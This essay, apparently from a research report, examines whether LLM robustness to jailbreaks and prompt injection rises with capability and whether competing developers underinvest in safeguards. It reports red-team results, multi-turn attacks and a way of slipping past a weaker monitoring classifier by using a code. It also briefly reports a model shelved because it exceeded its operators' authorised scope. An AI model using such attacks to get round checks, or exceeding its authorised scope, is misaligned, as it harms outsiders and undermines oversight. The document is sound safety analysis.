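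Even if robustness correlated perfectly with capability, the most capable model could still be easy to break, because the correlation only shows how models compare with each other. In the 2025 competition's follow-up test, most models broke the rules in nearly all of the simulated jobs within 10 to 100 attempts. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

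### How safeguard effort can create or reverse a correlation

Developers differ in how much they spend on safeguards, so a correlation between capability and robustness across models mixes the effect of capability with the effect of that spending. Suppose two developers sell three models each, and one, the careful developer, spends much more on safeguards. The table gives the share of attacks that each model resists in two imaginary markets.

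| Capability score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | +0.88 |
| Market 2 | 80% | 85% | 90% | 40% | 45% | 50% | −0.54 |

In market 1, capability has no effect on robustness. The two still have a correlation of +0.88, because the careful developer happens to sell the three most capable models, and its safeguards add 40 points to the robustness of each. The other developer's next model, though more capable, would not be more robust.

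In market 2, every ten points of capability add five points of resistance. But the careful developer now sells the three least capable models, and its safeguards add 55 points of resistance. The correlation across all the models is therefore negative, even though each developer's models become more robust as they become more capable.

Something like market 2 may explain part of the negative result from 2024. Ren and colleagues gave Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B similar capability scores, 0.72 and 1.10. But in later tests by Chen and colleagues, Mistral-7B's harm score without added defences was four times that of Llama-3-8B. The most capable of the 26 models in 2024, Mixtral 8x22B, also comes from Mistral. If it was as weakly safeguarded as Mistral-7B, it would have lowered the correlation for reasons unrelated to its capability.

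The 2026 preprint includes enough models to compare capability and jailbreak safety within each of six developers. The correlation between the two was +0.80 for Qwen's five models, +0.67 for Anthropic's five and +0.64 for OpenAI's eight. It was −0.40 for each of Meta, Google and Mistral, which had four models each. Correlations from so few models are weak evidence on their own, since four models in random order would give a correlation of −0.40 or lower 37.5% of the time. Anthropic's models also all scored close to the maximum, so tiny differences determined their order.

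Differences between developers are clearer. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues estimate an effect size of 0.57 for the developer, meaning that roughly 57% of the remaining variation is between developers rather than among models from the same developer. Leaving out one developer at a time gives values from 0.41 to 0.69. Among the more capable models, jailbreak safety ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove developers cause the difference, because MMLU and GPQA miss some kinds of ability.

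The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into them. Its most quoted evidence compares two systems released six months apart. The institute's experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of effort, because the later system may also have been more capable.

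Davies describes a better comparison, between two kinds of request to the same model. Jailbreaking it took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. General capability cannot explain this thirtyfold difference, since the model was the same. Davies credits the developers' investment in protecting against a narrow set of requests, for example with separate classifiers. Part of the difference may be that biological misuse is easier to define and block without affecting legitimate users.

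Developers may also choose to put more effort into guarding their more capable models, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin. If other developers do the same, robustness will rise with capability across models. But that robustness would come from deliberate work, and a developer who skipped the work wouldn't get it. A model's capability can also exceed that of its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of an attacker who talks to a model in a code that the model understands but a weaker monitoring classifier does not.

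### When inability looks like robustness

A model that can't carry out an attacker's instructions may appear to resist them. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with Llama-3.1-8B on InjecAgent, which tests whether a model that uses software tools obeys injected instructions. The model gave a usable output on only 116 of 300 items, and it resisted the injection in 31.9% of those. Its robustness is 73.7% if every unusable output counts as safe, but 12.3% if every unusable output counts as a successful attack. More capable models gave usable outputs more often, so how unusable outputs are counted affects how strongly robustness appears to depend on capability.

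The same small model had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, and the second-lowest GPQA score. Failed attempts at harm count as safe on AgentHarm, so some of that apparent safety may be incompetence. Counting failed attempts as safe lowers the correlation between capability and robustness, and it may have affected the 2024 jailbreak results too, since an attack also fails when the model can't follow it.

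Maple and colleagues found three large models that gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They list several possible reasons, including real robustness, failure to understand the disguised request, errors by the automated judges, and refusals triggered by a jailbreak's style regardless of what it asks for. A model that refuses because of style would also refuse harmless requests written in that style.

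Limits on the test itself can also make a model look robust. In *INFUSE* (2026), a comparison of 19 models, prompt injections succeeded in 19.6% of attacked runs on average but in only 3.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A spending cap had cut that model's runs short, so the low figure is not evidence of robustness.

### Prediction and intervention

If robustness is distinct from capability, a model's capability should not predict its robustness. Correlations across models are the right evidence for this claim, provided that researchers specify the attacks and the models. The claim is false for fixed collections of hard examples, but it has held up reasonably well so far for jailbreaks and prompt injections. There the correlations are mildly negative among early open models and mildly positive among recent ones, and both are far below the 67.5% correlation between one capability test and another.

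The relationship between robustness and capability could change. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations again whenever developers adopt new training methods. If a widely used defence worked better on more capable models, robustness would begin to rise with capability, and safety researchers could move on to other problems.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a property is valuable, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test scored by coin flips would also have a low correlation. Nor does a low correlation show that improving the property reduces capability. Developers can often improve calibration without any loss of accuracy, yet one standard measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with the accuracy of chat models in the same study. Another common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% because it also measures accuracy,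 so whether calibration looks distinct from capability depends on the measure used.

To learn whether extra capability makes a model more robust, or whether extra robustness makes it less capable, researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) applies this approach to the narrower question of why some jailbreak templates work on one model and not on another. It ranks 91 templates by effectiveness on each model, then compares the rankings between pairs of models whose training was controlled. The correlation was 0.98 for identically trained twins, 0.74 for other pairs that shared a training recipe, and 0.71 for pairs with different recipes. Successful jailbreaks transferred least often between models built on different base models, the pretrained models from which later training starts. Comparing released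 models could not have separated the effects of base and recipe, because released models usually differ in both. The experiment doesn't measure the downsides of safeguards or how much they raise robustness overall.

A direct test would train models of several sizes, give each size several levels of safeguard training, and have attackers with equal budgets attack every combination. Comparing sizes at the same level of safeguard training would isolate the effect of scale. Comparing levels at the same size would show how much more safeguard training improves robustness, and how much it reduces ability and increases over-refusal. Howe and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on small text classifiers. Only the developers could run it on the largest commercial models.

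## Whether competing developers provide too little robustness

Differences in jailbreak resistance between models seem to come more from developers' effort than from the models' capability. A developer that pays the full cost of a safeguard but receives only part of the benefit has a reason to invest too little in it, although customers, courts and regulators may push it to invest more.

### Who gains from a safeguard

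Suppose a classifier that blocks help with weapons costs its developer $3 million a year in computation and customers lost to over-refusal. Each year, the developer gains $1 million from a better reputation and fewer lawsuits, and people with no connection to the product gain $5 million because they suffer fewer attacks. These figures are invented, and the table below changes only the cost.

| Cost | Developer's net gain | Society's net gain | Result |
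|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 6 − 3 = +3 | No developer installs it, though society would gain |
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 6 − 0.5 = +5.5 | The developer installs it unprompted |
| 8 | 1 − 8 = −7 | 6 − 8 = −2 | No developer installs it, and none should |

Economists call the benefit of 5 an externality because it goes to people outside the transaction. Any cost between 1 and 6 leads to the result in the top row, so if cheaper screening brings the cost below 1, developers can gain enough to install a safeguard that nobody provided before. Liability can have the same effect. If courts made the developer pay for half of the outsiders' losses, its gain from the safeguard would rise from 1 to 3.5, which is enough to justify a cost of 3.

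In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, apply this reasoning to AI safety in general. They compare AI with cars, where a brake fault endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car, and expect the problem to be worse for AI. Buyers can't inspect a neural network for faults, and its developer may not understand the risks either. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse for a court to blame on one company. Others could exceed what the company can pay. If a company worth $10 billion caused $100 billion of damage, even a perfect court could make it pay for only a tenth of the loss.

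To study a bad case, Askell and her co-authors assume that companies seek only profit, though they don't believe this is true. They also warn that describing companies this way can help make it true.

### When attackers can switch models

The example so far assumes that a blocked attacker gives up. Suppose instead that developers A and B offer equally useful models, and misusers of each model do 5 units of harm to outsiders. If only one model has the safeguard, four-fifths of the misusers it blocks switch to the other model.

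If A alone installs the safeguard, it prevents only 1 of harm to outsiders. Adding A's private gain of 1 and subtracting the cost of 3 leaves society 1 worse off. If B then installs it too, that stops the 5 of harm from B's own misusers and the 4 that had moved over from A, so society gains 9 + 1 − 3 = 7. Most of the social value therefore depends on the last developer to act, but B's private gain is still only 1, so B has no more reason to act than A did.

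FAR.AI draws the same conclusion in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), writing that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the least secure models that attackers can reach. It adds that strong safeguards on other models still have some value, because each failed attempt may help security staff catch the attacker. They also have value when the strongly guarded model is the most capable one, because an attacker who switches to a less capable model gets less help.

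The weakest-link problem is much smaller for prompt injection. The attacker wants to harm a product's users, and a well-guarded product protects its own users even if the attacker moves on to a competitor's.

### Models of a race

Competition can also make safety a greater sacrifice for developers by making delay more harmful to them. The best-known model of this is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where several teams race to build the first transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the rules. Each team *i* has a capability *c<sub>i</sub>*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>* wins, and its *s<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

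A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the runner-up has to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can afford only as much safety as makes overtaking unattractive:

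$$s-\Delta\le(1-e)\,s\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s=\min\!\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and disaster follows 80% of the time. If *e* falls to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, safety rises to 0.5. A leader whose lead is at least as large as *e* takes every precaution.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the lead. When *n* teams draw their capabilities at random, the average gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1). If μ and *e* both equal 1, the average risk of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

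These results depend on a single race with a finishing line. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that companies in many industries do better by entering late and learning from the pioneer. If being first is worth little, the pressure to skimp on safety is weak. The model also leaves out the externality by assuming that the winner suffers from its own disaster. A developer whose jailbroken model helps someone attack a third party may lose far less than the victims do.

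More recent models differ on whether developers act more safely when they know more about each other. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams that know more about each other take greater risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. These results need not conflict. Knowing that a rival is close behind may encourage a developer to rush, while being able to check that the rival has slowed down may support an agreement. Greater openness between developers therefore won't reliably make a race safer.

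*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism and focuses on separately measuring the effects of discounting the future, the harm a disaster does to others, and the contest for first place. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models an industry that divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the industry into more firms moves resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects the outcome to be worse than nothing.

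In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A simplified game is only weak evidence about how a company with lawyers, regulators and a reputation to protect would behave. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model races between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) and find that falling behind does not always lead to recklessness. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

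Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains the safety-performance trade-off model, which Trager and co-authors used to study what happens when someone discovers a cheaper way to make AI safe. A company can use the discovery to release the same system at lower risk or a more capable system at the old level of risk. Competition favours the second use, and it can cancel the whole safety improvement. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because of a seatbelt.

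Companies stop cancelling out safety improvements once they reach the highest performance they can practically achieve. Any further safety improvement then reduces risk, because they cannot use it to raise performance. This leads to the odd prediction that small safety improvements help most when companies care little about safety and already operate at that limit, since cautious companies still have room to raise performance.

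Jailbreak defences can work this way, since Fable 5's classifiers let Anthropic release a more capable model to the public. Whether total risk rose depends on how well the classifiers work and what rivals would have released anyway.

### Pressure from customers, courts and reputation

A developer has a commercial reason to make its models resist prompt injection, because the victim is often its own customer. A company whose email assistant leaks its files will look for another supplier. Compared with the toy example, more of the benefit of robustness goes to buyers and less to outsiders, and buyers will pay for robustness if they can see it.

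Developers seem to treat resistance to prompt injection as a selling point. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes work to protect Gemini against instructions hidden in emails and documents, and presents Gemini 2.5 as the company's most secure model family to date. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives separate results for different products, which other developers' cards do not. In a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without extra safeguards and 2.09% with them. Competitors also work together on the problem. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes co-wrote the report on the public prompt-injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

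A later tracker from the security company Gray Swan found large differences in how well AI models resist attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models did almost as well. They compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Customer demand does less to protect users of open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer has no subscription to lose when a user suffers an attack.

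Reputation can also protect outsiders, provided that somebody finds out which developers are careless. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this in a race model. Two developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and a careless one earns nothing if it gets caught. Suppose that carelessness makes a developer *k* times as fast as a careful rival. Leaving aside the direct cost of safety and the prize for finishing first, being careful pays better when the probability of getting caught satisfies

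$$p>\frac{k-1}{2k}$$

The threshold is 25% for a developer that would be twice as fast and about 17% for one that would be one and a half times as fast. Independent tests raise *p*, so they can improve safety even when nobody can punish a developer.

FAR.AI's disclosures show that this pressure works but may not last. In 2025, FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade simulated users of harmful views when simply asked to. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer models from all three companies attempted this far less often, with rates falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* then found that Gemini 3 Pro had reversed Google's improvement and almost never refused, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still complied less than 10% of the time.

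Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customer pressure have made those companies bear more of the cost of failure. Courts are beginning to consider liability for chatbots. FAR.AI's researchers cite, as evidence of misuse, a BBC report on a Florida lawsuit which claims that OpenAI let ChatGPT assist mass shooters. If such suits succeed, developers will have to pay for harm to outsiders, up to the limit of what they can afford.

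### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared competing developers' defences against misuse that mainly harms outsiders. The researchers tested models on harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a collection of 67 mostly public techniques, and an experienced tester composed 500 more from the same collection. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one area.

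| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-composed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The dollar figures estimate what someone who already had FAR.AI's tools would spend on the search. They help compare models but are not market prices. The figures for the two strongest models are statistical lower bounds. If three in every 1,000 random attacks worked on a model, a test of 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none that worked.

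FAR.AI concludes that developers with weaker safeguards could improve them using existing methods. Every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against in their products. FAR.AI wrote in its launch post, "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Timm and colleagues, however, write that the strongest safeguards appear to be the result of more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a developer that started late could not have matched them quickly.

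The results for xAI's successive Grok models suggest that a company can improve protection in one subject without improving it in others. In biology, the area that developers and governments worry about most, the expert-composed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

### What else could explain the spread

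The attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because they are expensive, and acknowledge that these can be especially effective against the best-defended models. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have had more practice with this kind of test, since FAR.AI and others had tested their earlier systems. A developer that had trained against the public techniques in the collection could score perfectly without being secure.

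Adaptive tests by the network company Cisco support part of this objection. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares how 15 commercial models handle single-prompt attacks and attacks that develop over a conversation. In conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), it rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and reached 88% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%.

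The two studies used different models and requests, and Cisco did not look for universal jailbreaks. Still, adaptive attacks made the strong models look less secure and changed some rankings, but large differences between developers remained. The static test therefore probably exaggerates how safe Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are, but it is unlikely to have created the whole gap.

Cisco also found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of conversational attacks by 44.83 percentage points. According to Help Net Security, reasoning is off by default. The developer seems to have offered a cheaper, faster product without the robustness that was available, though customers who want quick answers may have preferred that.

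Grading errors can't explain the gap either. Compared with 600 human labels, the automated graders in FAR.AI's test wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. They missed successes at a similar rate for Grok and Gemini. However, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so the counts measure how often a model's safeguards failed but not how dangerous the answers were.

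Over-refusal is a more serious confound, because Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology queries when FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in the week of 13 July. But a perfect score did not require very high over-refusal. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the older Claude Opus 4.8, which had answered all the harmless exam questions used to test Fable 5's classifiers.

Developers may also use defences that can't be detected by testing a model's replies. A company could allow more answers, watch for patterns of misuse and ban the accounts responsible. That approach would score poorly on the leaderboard even if it stopped some attackers before they did harm, but it would do little against someone who needed only one useful answer.

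Other comparisons put the same companies in a similar order. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) reports that adversarial prompts got past Anthropic's model 2% of the time and Google's Gemini 62% of the time. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026), from F5, which sells security products, ranked Claude Fable 5 first in its August index and Grok 4.5 last. But a later copy of the index, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, lists Grok 4.7 High third, just ahead of Claude Opus 5. If that reflects a real improvement, xAI closed much of the gap within months, which supports FAR.AI's claim that it could and weakens the claim that competition leaves such gaps open indefinitely.

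### Pledges, delays and audits in 2026

Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 fits the race models. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety also depends on the size of its lead. But the pledge concerned the pace of development, and Anthropic's safeguards against misuse were among the strongest in FAR.AI's tests five months later, so a company can give up one precaution under competition and still maintain another.

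In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised. Nothing in the report suggests that a law required the decision, so it counts against the view that developers always put speed first. It is weaker evidence that they would delay a release to protect outsiders, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can also harm the paying customer. By December, Gray Swan's tracker included a GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay may not have hurt OpenAI much.

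Governments have mostly tried to make developers' precautions easier to check. In September, all four companies in FAR.AI's comparison signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a developer that ignores it risks only its reputation.

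Legal audit duties, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, are harder to ignore. Customers, insurers and courts can use audits to identify careless developers, which raises *p* in the reputation model above, although audits don't make developers pay for harm to outsiders. How much audits help depends on whether the auditors try new attacks or only a fixed list. FAR.AI also suggests making a shared standard a condition of government contracts. Developers would then earn revenue from a safeguard that otherwise mostly benefits outsiders.

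### Underprovision or a different view of the risk

A developer might leave out a safeguard because most of the benefit would go to other people. Another might leave it out because it believes that the danger is small, or that blocking scientists and security staff would do more harm than the attacks. Both would score badly on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but only the first provides less robustness than its own estimate of the risk would justify.

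Developers' statements about the risk help to separate these explanations. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) states that the company adds safeguards against requests that lower the barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and that it tests resistance to jailbreaks. So xAI did not regard those requests as harmless, and a universal jailbreak for them that takes little effort to find would be a failure by its own standard. xAI may still have believed that few people would use one successfully, or it may have lacked the time and skill to prevent one.

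A comparison within one company controls for its skill and resources. Google's Gemini 4 models led Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, where customers bear much of the harm, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in FAR.AI's tests, where outsiders would bear much of it. An externality would produce this pattern. The models are from different generations, though, and testing the same model against both kinds of attack would give much better evidence. The Media Ecosystem Observatory also found that Gemini often gave explicit guidance in response to requests about self-harm, which doesn't fit the pattern because the likely victim is the user.

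How a developer responds to change would be even more informative. If new liability led it to add a safeguard while its estimate of the danger stayed the same, it had been providing too little robustness. If it acted on new evidence of danger with no change in liability or customer demand, its earlier view of the risk was probably sincere. If it left out an effective safeguard that cost almost nothing and blocked almost no harmless requests, an externality alone could not explain the omission, because even a small private benefit would justify adding the safeguard.

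Developers' attitudes to common rules offer another test. In the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe, each company would prefer that all of them took more care, but doesn't want to do so alone. Such a company should welcome an enforceable duty that binds its rivals equally, while a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated should still oppose it. Public statements of support are unreliable evidence, since a company that already has strong safeguards may back a rule because it would burden competitors. Better evidence of the problem would be a developer with weak safeguards asking for a rule that it would have to spend money to meet.
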